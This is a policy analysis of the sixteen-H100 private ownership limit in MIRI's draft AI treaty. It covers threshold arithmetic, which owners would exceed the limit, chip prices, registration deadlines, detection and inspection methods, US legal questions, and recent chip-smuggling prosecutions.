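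But 10,000 H100s would reach the Strict Threshold in 28 hours. For a prohibited run to take at least a year, the limit could be no higher than about 32 H100s, roughly 300 times smaller than the clusters outsiders can reliably find. Scher and colleagues admit that enforcing a limit of sixteen is "likely to be challenging" and say they did not go lower partly because lower limits would be even less feasible.

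MIRI wants to leave hobbyists alone, so the limit cannot be too low. For the Monitored Threshold to also take two years to reach, the limit would have to be about 0.16 H100-equivalents, less than half of one GeForce RTX 5090. The agreement would then cover ordinary gaming computers.

Other proposals have higher limits because they also allow much larger training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list two. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and others, would require a licence for hardware above 10^17 operations a second, or about 100 H100s at their 16-bit speed. Aguirre's proposal sets the threshold at 10^18, or about 1,000 H100s. Both would prohibit training runs above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's Strict Threshold. On the assumptions behind the table, 100 H100s would take more than 300 years to reach 10^27, and 1,000 would take about 32.

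Measured against their own thresholds, these limits are therefore more cautious than MIRI's, which would let an owner reach the threshold in two years. But they would leave far more computing power unsupervised. In a year, 1,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, thirty times the largest run MIRI would allow. Anyone who wants to raise MIRI's limit from sixteen to a thousand therefore has to explain why the Strict Threshold should be higher too, or accept that unmonitored owners could pass it in less than two weeks.

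### Eight or sixteen

In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write of making it illegal for individuals to own more than "(say) eight unmonitored H100 GPUs". The "say" marks eight as an illustration, not the result of a calculation like this one. They may have picked it because manufacturers commonly build H100s into servers of eight. A limit of eight therefore allows one full server, and a limit of sixteen allows two.

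MIRI's treaty also began with eight. Scher said in the talk that the draft set the limit at "like eight H100 equivalents", which he priced at $200,000 to $300,000, and that the content might change. By the time MIRI put the draft online, the limit was sixteen. In a footnote, MIRI calls sixteen probably still safe but does not explain why it doubled the number. Enforcement seems to have been part of the reason, since Scher and colleagues mention in their defense of sixteen in the November report that lower limits are increasingly hard to enforce.

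That argument gives a stronger reason to reject a limit of one than to choose between eight and sixteen. Satellites and power records would reveal only much larger clusters, so authorities would depend on sales records and owners' reports under either limit. A limit of eight would affect more people, because it would also cover anyone who keeps between nine and sixteen H100s together, such as a laboratory with two full servers.

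A limit of eight chips would halve the amount of training an unmonitored owner could do. GPT-3, the 2020 language model that OpenAI later developed into the first version of ChatGPT, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Sixteen H100s could do that much training in under eight months, while eight would need about fifteen months. With today's methods, the resulting model would probably be better than GPT-3, but its training run would still be much smaller than those used for current leading models.

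Scher and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be lowered, for example to eight. The Coalition Technical Body would assess the number and change it as needed. The main reason to lower it would be that developers had found ways to reach the same capability with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, going from sixteen to eight would offset only about seven and a half months of progress, so a regulator who lowered the limit for this reason would probably have to lower it again.

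### Whether ignorance calls for a low number

One objection is that neither eight nor sixteen has a scientific basis, because nobody knows what number is safe. The If Anyone Builds It supplement agrees that nobody knows, but treats this as a reason for a low limit. It argues that humanity should not try to find out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes risky. It says that everyone dies if the limit is too high, while a limit that is too low only makes interesting projects harder for the few people who can afford nine H100s, at a total cost of at least $270,000. Scher similarly compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows that the edge is getting closer but not where it is, and should brake early.

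If the stakes are as unequal as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, that is a good reason to leave a wide margin, but it does not determine how wide. The same reasoning would favor a limit of one chip over eight, and zero over one, since each reduction removes some risk while burdening a few more people. Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain why they stop at eight. Scher and colleagues base their limit of sixteen on the burden on hobbyists and the difficulty of enforcement, not on how dangerous a seventeenth chip would be.

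A limit that is too low could also increase the danger. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that enforcement becomes more expensive as more people become able to violate an agreement. If an agency has to check thousands of offices that each have two servers, it has fewer inspectors to look for a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips. Governments might also refuse to join, or enforce the rule half-heartedly, if it angered too many of their companies and universities. The supplement counts only the inconvenience to owners as a drawback of a low limit, not these effects on safety.

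Roughly 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, and none was dangerous as far as Scher knew when he gave his talk. Sixteen H100s would need twenty years to reach 10^25 FLOP, while about 300 could do it in just over a year. A critic could therefore have argued, on the evidence of 2025, that a limit of 300 was safe enough.

A defender of sixteen would have to justify the difference, a factor of nearly twenty, as a margin for error. There are reasons to want one: models have become more capable since Scher spoke, better methods would let an owner do more with the same chips, and a model may have dangerous abilities that its testers have missed. This is a stronger case for a low limit than ignorance alone, because critics and defenders can use evidence about actual models to argue about the size of the margin. The choice of sixteen then depends on a judgement about how much progress to guard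 against, and new evidence could justify a higher or lower limit.

### Several holdings below the limit

Because the limit applies to each set of chips separately, several holdings below sixteen could contribute to the same training run. Six holdings of fifteen H100s each would total 90 chips. If they worked together without losing any speed, they would reach the Strict Threshold in about 130 days, compared with two years for one holding of sixteen. In practice they would lose some speed, but the two-year figure is reassuring only if owners act alone.

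The agreement addresses this mainly by banning the combination of small holdings, and the memory test makes combining them more expensive. Article VIII also restricts research into distributed training to keep the methods from improving.

An official would still have to discover that holdings which each look lawful are connected. A lower limit would help a little, because the same total capacity would need more sites and probably more people, any of whom might report it. Scher and colleagues want the sales monitoring in Article V to start above one H100-equivalent, so that states notice when someone is assembling a larger cluster.

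Scher and colleagues decided against requiring every such chip to be registered. They expect few "loose" H100s to remain unaccounted for once states have catalogued the covered clusters, but they don't estimate how many chips are in small holdings today. That number matters because, as they write elsewhere in the report, the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Combining enough chips for a large run would be difficult if small holdings contain only a few thousand in total, but if they contain hundreds of thousands, safety would depend much more on the ban on combining chips than on setting the limit at sixteen.

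## Which owners would be over the limit

In Article V, Scher and colleagues describe sets of sixteen H100s as "rarely owned by individuals", without giving ownership figures. The claim is probably right, but it leaves out small organizations such as university groups and start-ups, which can exceed the limit with equipment that is ordinary for their work.

### Seven examples

The table applies the count to seven hypothetical owners, using NVIDIA's specifications. It assumes each owner keeps all their chips in one building, so the chips are counted together.

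| Owner | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Limit of 16 | Limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC with one RTX 5090 | 0.42 | 32 | Under | Under |
| Home machine with eight RTX 3090s | 1.15 | 192 | Under | Under |
| Animation studio with 60 RTX 4090s | 20.0 | 1,440 | Over | Over |
| Former mining site with 200 RTX 3080s | 24.1 | 2,000 | Over | Over |
| University group with two eight-chip H100 servers | 16.0 | 1,280 | At the limit, not over | Over |
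| University group with three such servers | 24.0 | 1,920 | Over | Over |
| Start-up with one eight-chip B200 server | 18.2 | 1,440 | Over | Over |

The studio's result comes from the following calculation. NVIDIA advertises the RTX 4090, its top gaming card of 2022, at 1,321 trillion AI operations a second. That speed is for 8-bit numbers in the mode that skips zeros, so an official would halve it to 660.6 and multiply by 8, which gives a TPP of about 5,285. For sixty cards:

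60 × 5,285 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 20.0 H100-equivalents

The studio could have kept 47 of its 60 cards without passing the speed limit. The 60 cards have 24 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,440 in total, which also puts the studio over the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes.

A different reading of the definition would change the result. Training software usually multiplies 16-bit numbers but keeps the running total in 32 bits. NVIDIA's gaming cards do this at half speed, while an H100 does not slow down. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) appears to use the lower speed when it puts an RTX 3090 at 70 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If officials compared the chips on this kind of arithmetic, the studio would have about 10 H100-equivalents and the mining site about 12. Both figures are below the limit of 16, so the two owners would be over it only if a gaming card's memory counts, which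 the drafts leave open.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites Scher and colleagues' work to support the statement that governance proposals generally do not cover consumer hardware. That is true of a single gaming card at home, but less clearly true of sixty gaming cards in one room.

Many cryptocurrency mining sites lost their main business in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped paying people to mine it with graphics cards. The cards in a mining rig typically have very slow connections to the rest of the machine, so a mining site would be a poor place to train a large model. The drafts would still count its chips in full, because the chips are in the same place.

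### Individuals

The largest survey of home computers is the Steam Hardware Survey, which Valve runs among users of Steam, its online games shop. *Emulating Heterogeneous Client Execution in Federated Learning* (2026) treats it as a reasonable guide to consumer hardware because Steam has more than 100 million monthly users, but warns that it may lean towards people who play games. Valve reports how common each graphics card is but not how many cards each person owns, so the survey can't show how many people own many cards.

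A gaming PC normally has one graphics card, and going by the specifications, even an RTX 5090 uses less than 3 percent of the limit. A hobbyist with eight older cards, which is unusual, uses about 7 percent.

People who buy desktop machines for AI would also find it hard to reach the limit. *OpenJarvis* (2026), which is about running AI on personal devices, lists two such products from NVIDIA: the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory, and the DGX Spark, a small computer with 128 gigabytes. An owner would need fourteen of the cards to exceed the memory limit, and they would count as only about seven H100-equivalents by speed. Eleven Sparks would also exceed it if shared memory counts, although together they are not much faster than one H100.

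Electricity is another obstacle. Seventeen H100s can draw about 12 kilowatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers, while an ordinary American wall socket supplies less than 2. An owner could have a house rewired, but renting space in a data centre would probably be easier.

Very few individuals are probably over the limit, but the evidence for this is indirect. Nobody appears to have counted the people who build AI machines at home or who kept their mining racks, so "rarely" could mean a few dozen people worldwide or several thousand.

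### Universities

Surveys of academics seem to show that the limit would hardly affect them. Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 researchers at 35 institutions about their equipment in April 2024. Most could use between one and eight GPUs at a time, and only 10 percent had access to any H100s. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that accepted papers from 2022 to 2024 used a median of four GPUs.

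Later evidence on language research is similar. For *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected GPU counts from papers at three leading conferences. Among the 2025 papers that gave a count, 11.7 percent used nine or more. The median paper's hardware could perform 1,248 trillion operations a second, equal to four A100s or about 1.3 H100-equivalents. However, papers often understate what researchers used. When Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' own reports, 65 of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper indicated.

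More importantly, these figures measure what one researcher or project uses, while the limit applies to everything in the building. A doctoral student who runs jobs on four GPUs often borrows them from a cluster with hundreds. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) gives some idea of how concentrated the hardware is. Of 229 respondents from universities and industry, 62 percent had access to fewer than eight GPUs, while 15 people had access to more than a hundred each and accounted for 85.6 percent of the total GPUs.

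*Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (Kitaeff, Betbeder-Matibet and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring ownership. It lists the GPUs that nine research institutions had in their own clusters in October 2024. Each institution had between 38 and 490. CSIRO, the national science agency, had 444 H100s, almost 28 times the limit. The University of Adelaide had 200 A100s, equivalent to about 63 H100s.

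The older clusters are closer to the limit. The University of Sydney had 108 V100s, a chip from 2017, which are equivalent to only about 14 H100s. But even the smaller version of the V100 has 16 gigabytes of memory, so the cluster had at least 1,728 gigabytes and would be over the memory limit. The University of Western Australia's 38 GPUs were a mixture of older models, equivalent to at most about 12 H100s. Whether they would be over the memory limit depends on how many of each model the university had.

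Universities have a financial reason to keep such machines. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. They found that an eight-chip A100 server cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

### Companies

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. All other owners together therefore had more than four million H100-equivalents.

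Nobody seems to know how much of that is in small clusters. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a sizeable share under "Other", meaning customers outside the biggest cloud companies, the leading AI developers and China. It also covers only chips made for data centres, so it would miss the animation studio. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) focuses on much larger machines, and even so its dataset has a plausible match for only about half of the largest training runs.

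The gap matters because if just one percent of the four million chips were in clusters of 24, or three ordinary servers, roughly 1,700 owners would hold them. The true share could be several times higher or lower than one percent.

The limit would therefore mainly affect organizations. The largest companies own most of the affected chips, but they already keep them in data centres that inspectors could visit. Small organizations with a few servers in a back room would have to change more about how they work, and they probably far outnumber the individuals over the limit. Scher and colleagues defend the number they chose by pointing to hobbyists and consumers, the people it would affect least.

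### What they would have to do and could still do

The owners of the gaming PC and the eight-card machine could keep using them as before. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, the eight-card machine would have to train continuously for over three months to reach the Monitored Threshold. A university group with exactly two H100 servers could also keep them but could not add another card.

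The other four owners could keep their chips but would have to house them in a declared, monitored facility.

The studio mostly uses its cards for rendering, which could continue because Scher and colleagues say that monitored chips may do work unrelated to AI. But if the cards are in the artists' workstations, the studio would have to move the workstations or their cards out of the office and have the artists work over a network. The studio might reasonably ask why it should have to do this when it doesn't train AI models.

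The mining site could keep mining other cryptocurrencies. It already resembles a small data centre, so the state might declare the site itself, unless the Coalition Technical Body asked for fewer locations. If the owner preferred to sell the cards to gamers, they would have to give notice of each transfer, and an official could regard a sale during the first 120 days as an attempt to break up the cluster.

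For the university group with three servers, the simplest solution would be to move them into the university's central cluster, if the state has declared that cluster. But under Article V, states should also avoid keeping AI chips beside unrelated computers, and research clusters commonly combine the two. Scher and colleagues concede that separating them may not be worth the inconvenience.

The group could run existing models and train small ones much as it does now. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, its 24 H100s would take about five days to reach the Monitored Threshold. Under Article IV, the group would have to submit its training code and data before a longer run and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. It could use only methods on an approved list, which would seriously restrict computer scientists who study new training methods. These rules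 depend on the size of the run, so they would also apply to the group with two servers.

The start-up might have the least to do. If it already rents space for its B200 server in a commercial data centre, the server could stay there under monitoring, but the company would have to move a server kept in its office. It could still serve customers with an existing model, and could adapt one without approval in runs of up to about six days. Article IV lets the Coalition Technical Body make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, so a company that analyses X-rays might get permission for larger runs.

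### What it costs to pass the limit

Scher and colleagues' price of $500,000 is accurate for sixteen H100s, but it is more than an owner would have to spend to go over the limit. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* gives a price of $25,000 to $40,000 for a new H100 from mid-2024 into early 2026, so seventeen would cost at least $425,000. Older chips are cheaper, and because of the memory test, an owner can go over the limit with less computing speed than sixteen H100s provide.

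Thirty-three 40-gigabyte A100s have 1,320 gigabytes of memory, just over the limit. Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, reports that specialist dealers asked about $7,800 for a refurbished A100 of this size in the third quarter of 2026. At that price, 33 would cost about $257,000. He also quotes an anonymous online commenter who put used cards at $2,000 to $4,000. At those prices, 33 would cost $66,000 to $132,000, but an anonymous comment is weak evidence, and Laurent warns that none of his figures represents the whole market.

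Gaming cards could be cheaper still. Khandelwal and colleagues priced the RTX 3090 at $1,300 in 2024. At that price, 54 cards, which together have just over 1,280 gigabytes of memory, would have cost about $70,000. If their memory counts, a fairly small business or a wealthy enthusiast could afford to exceed the limit.

### Whether prices will fall

Computer hardware usually loses value quickly, so one would expect more people to be able to afford a covered cluster each year. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that a new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months and lowers what buyers will pay for older ones.

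Used GPU prices reached a record in March 2026, according to an index from Barkr, a company that collects data on used GPU sales. The index, which compares the same models over time, stood at 118.2, up from 100 in July 2024, so a typical used card had become about 18 percent more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* similarly describes surge pricing in the rental market, where demand exceeded supply. However, Philpot reports that used H100s had earlier sold for as much as $50,000 during the shortage of mid-2024, and that their price then dropped sharply.

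A shortage can delay the fall in prices for years but probably won't prevent it. The A100 is about two years older than the H100. If H100s sold in 2028 for what refurbished A100s cost in 2026, seventeen of them would cost about $133,000, roughly a quarter of the price Scher and colleagues rely on. The chips would need as much electricity as before, which would still deter most people from keeping them at home.

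### Faster chips

An organization would need fewer chips to exceed a fixed limit if the chips were newer. A buyer of eight-chip H100 servers would pass the limit with the third server, while a buyer of eight-chip B200 servers would pass it with the first. The Decoder reports that by January 2026 the even newer B300 brought in most of NVIDIA's AI revenue, while the H100's share had fallen below 10 percent. Eight B300s are also over the limit, so a laboratory that replaced its only H100 server with an eight-chip B300 server could go from half the limit to above it without owning more chips.

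Gaming cards are much further from the limit. NVIDIA's best gaming card rose from 0.14 H100-equivalents in 2020 to 0.33 in 2022 and 0.42 in 2025. At the average pace of those years, a single card would reach 16 in about fifteen years. At the slower pace since 2022, it would take more than thirty. Three products are too few for a reliable forecast, but a fixed limit seems unlikely to cover ordinary gamers for a long time.

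Someone with several cards would reach the limit earlier. A workstation with four top gaming cards counts as about 1.7 H100-equivalents today and would pass it in about nine years at the faster pace.

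## How owners would be found, registered and made to comply

A university group with three eight-chip H100 servers would be over the limit, but the authorities might not know about them. They would have to find the chips, check what the group tells them and get the chips moved to a declared facility. Appendix D of the November 2025 report by Scher and colleagues proposes how a state could do this. Each government would look for clusters in its own country, and other governments would check that it had not overlooked or hidden any. These international checks are mainly meant to uncover secret state projects, which would probably be large, so private owners near the limit would deal mostly with their own government.

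### Declaration and the schedule

Everyone with a covered cluster would have to report it to the national authorities from the day the agreement entered into force. The university group would probably know that the rule applied to it, and would have to supply the details for the state's register, including how its chips are connected. An animation studio with sixty gaming cards might not realise it was covered, because it doesn't think of itself as owning an AI cluster, so the government would have to publicise the rule well beyond the AI industry.

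The authorities would register the largest clusters first. The table compares the deadlines in Appendix D with the time the smallest cluster in each size range would take to reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

| Clusters above this many H100-equivalents | Registered by | Time for a cluster of this size to reach the Strict Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
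| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines closely follow the training times only for the smallest clusters in each range. Officials would reach a cluster of 100 chips shortly before it could finish a prohibited run, but clusters near the top of a range could finish long before the deadline. A hidden cluster of 900 chips could finish in 13 days, but officials would have until day 100 to find it. A cluster of 99 chips could finish in about 118 days, and officials would have two years to find it.

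Scher and colleagues expect states to be monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect, which would make it easier to register the largest clusters on the first day. They also calculate that states would register most of the world's chips quickly, even though most clusters would take longer. That calculation extends a statistical pattern from the dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers much bigger machines, so it is weak evidence of how many two- or three-server clusters exist.

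### 120 days or two years

Article V sets a 120-day deadline for every covered cluster, but Appendix D gives a state two years for clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. A state that followed the appendix could therefore be in breach of the agreement from day 121.

The two periods could be reconciled by treating the shorter one as the deadline for owners and the longer one as time to search for undeclared clusters. Appendix D partly supports this, because it expects owners to have reported all covered clusters by day 100. But Article V requires the state to find and move the clusters, not just collect reports. In their notes on that article, Scher and colleagues mention staged deadlines as an alternative to a single one, but warn that these would give states more opportunity to hide chips. Private owners would have more opportunity too. Negotiators could keep the 120 days for declared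 clusters and set a separate, longer deadline for the search.

### Searching for undeclared clusters

Chipmakers, distributors and server manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro would hand over their sales records for the previous few years, and officials would compare these with the declarations. If the university group had bought its servers new and failed to declare them, officials would probably find them through the manufacturer's invoice. The records would be less helpful if the group had bought the servers second-hand from a bankrupt start-up, because the manufacturer would know only the first buyer.

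Scher and colleagues rate how much eleven methods would help domestic authorities at each cluster size. The ratings are their own judgements and do not come from trials.

| Method | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
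| Storage and compensation programmes | – | Somewhat | Very useful | Very useful |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Somewhat | – | – |
| Power monitoring | Somewhat | – | – | – |
| Informants and interviews | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
| Tracking through chip firmware | – | – | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Sting operations | – | – | Very useful | Very useful |
| Black-market monitoring | – | Somewhat | Very useful | Very useful |
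| Whistleblower programmes | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |

Satellites can pick out a data centre with 10,000 chips by its size, electrical substation and heat, but they cannot detect 24 chips in a university basement. Those chips draw about 17 kilowatts, not counting cooling, and that much is easy to miss in a large building's electricity bill.

The four methods with the top rating at 16 H100-equivalents are mandatory reporting, compensation, stings and black-market monitoring. An honest owner would comply with the reporting rule, and a reluctant one might respond to compensation. Stings, in which police pose as buyers or sellers of chips, would catch only people who trade. Monitoring the black market, including repair shops and informal resellers, has the same limitation. None of the four would reliably catch an owner who bought two or three servers openly some years ago,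 does not report them and never sells them.

To find that owner, the authorities would need one of the methods that Scher and colleagues consider only somewhat useful at this size. They might find an invoice, or the technician who installed the cooling might mention the job in an interview. An employee might also report the chips, and Article X would protect them from being fired or prosecuted for it. Firmware, the software built into a chip, could be updated to report the chip's location, but the owner could decline the update. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling the update with security patches to make it harder to refuse.

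Foreign governments would have fewer ways to check compliance. They could not run stings in another country, and would depend more on declarations, sales records and whistleblowers. The report rates sales records as very useful for international verification, even at 16 H100-equivalents, but only somewhat useful to domestic authorities. It does not explain the difference.

### Inspection

Once officials suspected a building, they would have to inspect it. In announcing their report, Scher and colleagues describe the limit as the number of chips permitted in any one unmonitored facility, which is roughly what an inspector would check. An inspector would easily recognise a large data centre from the inside, but three servers fit in one cabinet and may stand among machines that have no AI chips, so the inspector would have to open the machines or read their serial numbers.

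National officials would do nearly all of this work for small clusters. Article X also provides for challenge inspections, in which an international team visits a suspected site, but it allows at most 20 a year in each country. The November draft requires the Executive Council to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. In the online draft, MIRI lets the council decide by majority, so neither country could block an inspection alone.

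The country has 24 hours to let the inspection team in. An owner could load three servers into a van in that time but would struggle to empty a data centre. Officials may watch the site while they wait and search vehicles that leave, so the delay mainly helps an owner who hears about the inspection before the officials arrive.

### Moving or selling the chips

Under Appendix D, a data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where it is, with cameras and seals to show tampering. Owners of fewer than 1,000 would have to move their chips to a secure site. There is no general rule for sites between those sizes, and whether their chips could stay would presumably depend on whether officials could secure the building.

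Moving the university group's servers might involve national officials, international inspectors and a record of everyone who handled them. The group could keep ownership of its chips and use them remotely, or the government could buy them. Scher and colleagues suggest inducements such as cheap electricity. Running 24 H100s for a year costs about $19,000 before cooling, at 13 cents a kilowatt-hour. Even free electricity would therefore be a modest reward for giving up control of hardware that cost well over $600,000. A good purchase price would be more persuasive.

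Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price to stop anyone from repairing and using them. The 120-day deadline might be hard to meet even if every owner cooperated. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states might have to build more data-centre space before they could house all the chips.

### Could a private person buy one new chip?

After the initial round-up, the authorities would have to stop people from assembling new clusters one chip at a time. The report treats single chips inconsistently. Appendix D's timetable gives "Never" as the deadline for registering a single H100. The notes on Article V are similarly lenient, calling only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. Read literally, that threshold would exclude the sale of a single H100, which counts as exactly one, but cover the sale of a single B200.

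The articles themselves are much stricter. In the November draft, Article V requires the Coalition Technical Body to approve any transfer of AI chips in advance, while the online draft only gave the agency a chance to observe transfers. Article VI requires monitors to track every newly made AI chip through production and sale until it is installed in a declared covered cluster, with no exception for chips meant for desktop computers.

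A person who wants one new H100 could probably buy it but not take it home. The purchase should go through because Article VI presumes approval for sales within member states. The buyer could then have the chip installed in a declared data centre and use it remotely. In practice, Article V's permission to keep small numbers of chips elsewhere would apply to chips that were already privately owned when the agreement began.

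Under this reading, the ownership limit would matter less each year. Private owners could keep up to sixteen old H100s at home, and perhaps trade them with approval, but could not replace them with new ones. As the old chips broke down, the stock of unmonitored chips would shrink towards zero. This would serve the agreement's purpose, but the rule would be much stricter than a limit of sixteen suggests.

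Scher and colleagues may not have intended to keep all new chips out of private homes. They worry in their notes that private citizens could build a cluster from "loose" chips, and the monitoring of sales they propose would be less useful if no new chips could reach those homes. Article VI could also be read as restricting only sales by states, because it says "no Party" may sell AI chips without authorisation and the parties are states. A shop might then not need authorisation to sell to a customer, but the requirement to track new chips into declared clusters would still apply.

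The strict reading is hard to defend because it would cover gaming cards. The definition of AI chips includes GPUs, so a new RTX 5090 would also have to go to a monitored data centre, where it would be of little use for gaming. The notes on Article VI identify current AI chips partly by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which gaming cards lack, so an annex could apply the tracking rule only to chips with such memory.

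That would still leave the single H100. Negotiators could add an exception for buyers who stay under the limit, but sellers would then have to know how many chips each buyer already has. To check this reliably, the state would need the register of individual chips and sales that Scher and colleagues chose not to require.

### Penalties

The drafts require penalties only for restricted AI research, but a state could hardly enforce Article V without punishing people who hide clusters.

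Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, with which Congress applied an arms-control treaty to American companies. A similar law for chips could distinguish an owner who misses the declaration deadline from one who hides chips to train a prohibited model. If both faced prison, the late owner would have a reason not to come forward. An amnesty for late declarations would help, especially for people who didn't know that the law covered their gaming cards.

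Article XII allows member states to take "Protective Actions", including the seizure of chip clusters, against a state "or other actor" that is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. This could in principle include a private group. The actions are a last resort and must be proportionate, so they would probably not be used against a university that kept three undeclared servers for ordinary research.

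### Search powers

Article V requires states to give inspectors timely access to facilities, transport hubs and records. It does not distinguish between warehouses and homes or mention warrants, so national law would have to address both points.

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects homes and businesses against unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court held in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) that housing inspectors generally need a warrant if the occupant refuses to let them in. Inspectors can get a warrant for a reasonable programme of routine inspections, even without evidence against that home. Businesses in a few closely regulated industries have less protection, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court declined to treat hotels as one of these industries. An ordinary office with a few servers would probably not count as closely regulated either.

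Under the 1998 chemical weapons law, officials must get a warrant if an owner refuses consent to an inspection. The same approach could work for chips when officials have an invoice for three servers and no matching declaration. It would work less well if they had only a vague suspicion, which is likely to be common with clusters this small.

### Compensation

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use this power to centralise chips. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that the government's duty to pay covers movable goods as well as land. If the government took the university group's servers outright, it would almost certainly owe the group money.

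It is less clear what the government would owe if the group kept legal ownership of the chips and could still use them remotely. The government could argue that it was only regulating where dangerous equipment is kept. The group could reply that it had lost physical possession of the chips and the right to modify them or run what it liked on them. No court appears to have decided a case like this. Judges would also have to decide whether to value the chips at their price before the agreement or at a later price that the restrictions had lowered.

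Buying the chips in small clusters might be affordable. If these clusters held one percent of the chips not owned by the five largest owners, or about 40,000 H100s, buying them all at $25,000 each would cost $1 billion. Even several times that amount would be small compared with what the largest technology companies spend on data centres each year. Compensation is one of the few methods that Scher and colleagues rate highly for small clusters, so paying owners generously may cost less than searching for their chips.

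### What smuggling cases show

American export controls already require governments and companies to track AI chips, and people have evaded them on a large scale. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) reports that federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, on three charges on 1 October. Prosecutors allege that he sent servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* dates the alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024 and reports that he could face more than 20 years in prison.

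The case shows that sales records can both mislead and help investigators. Lui allegedly gave manufacturers false documents naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, so their records would have listed the wrong countries. But investigators later found documents tracing servers to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes a purchase order for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, a packing list for Kuala Lumpur and an email reporting that all 27 had gone on to China. If each server had eight chips, the order contained 216 H100s, more than thirteen times the ownership limit. The charges came about two years after the last shipments.

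Inspectors can also be deceived. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports the accusation that the group used fake equipment to mislead an American inspector. The Super Micro co-founder among them has pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times. If the accusation is true, inspectors would need to do more than count boxes. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that Taiwanese authorities also indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of the newer B300.

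Prosecutions do not show how many smugglers escape. Scher and colleagues put the number of H100s already smuggled into China at 100,000 to 1 million, but give no source. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. At the price in Lui's purchase order, the two American cases alone would amount to about 80,000 H100s, although some of the servers probably contained other chips.

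These cases are an imperfect guide to how a treaty would work. The buyers broke American rules that China had little reason to help enforce. Under MIRI's proposal, China would have to find the chips itself, and could offer an amnesty to companies that declared them. But smugglers move hundreds of chips at a time and leave invoices, shipping records and bank transfers behind, while an owner with 16 H100s could exceed the limit by acquiring one more.

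### American bills on chip location

The United States may soon require chipmakers to track exported chips. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop buyers abroad from passing advanced chips on to China. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

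The Chip Security Act would do little to enforce an ownership limit inside the United States. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March, which covers chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. It would not cover 24 H100s that a company in Texas bought from an American dealer. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, but keeping more than sixteen chips would not make someone a prohibited user.

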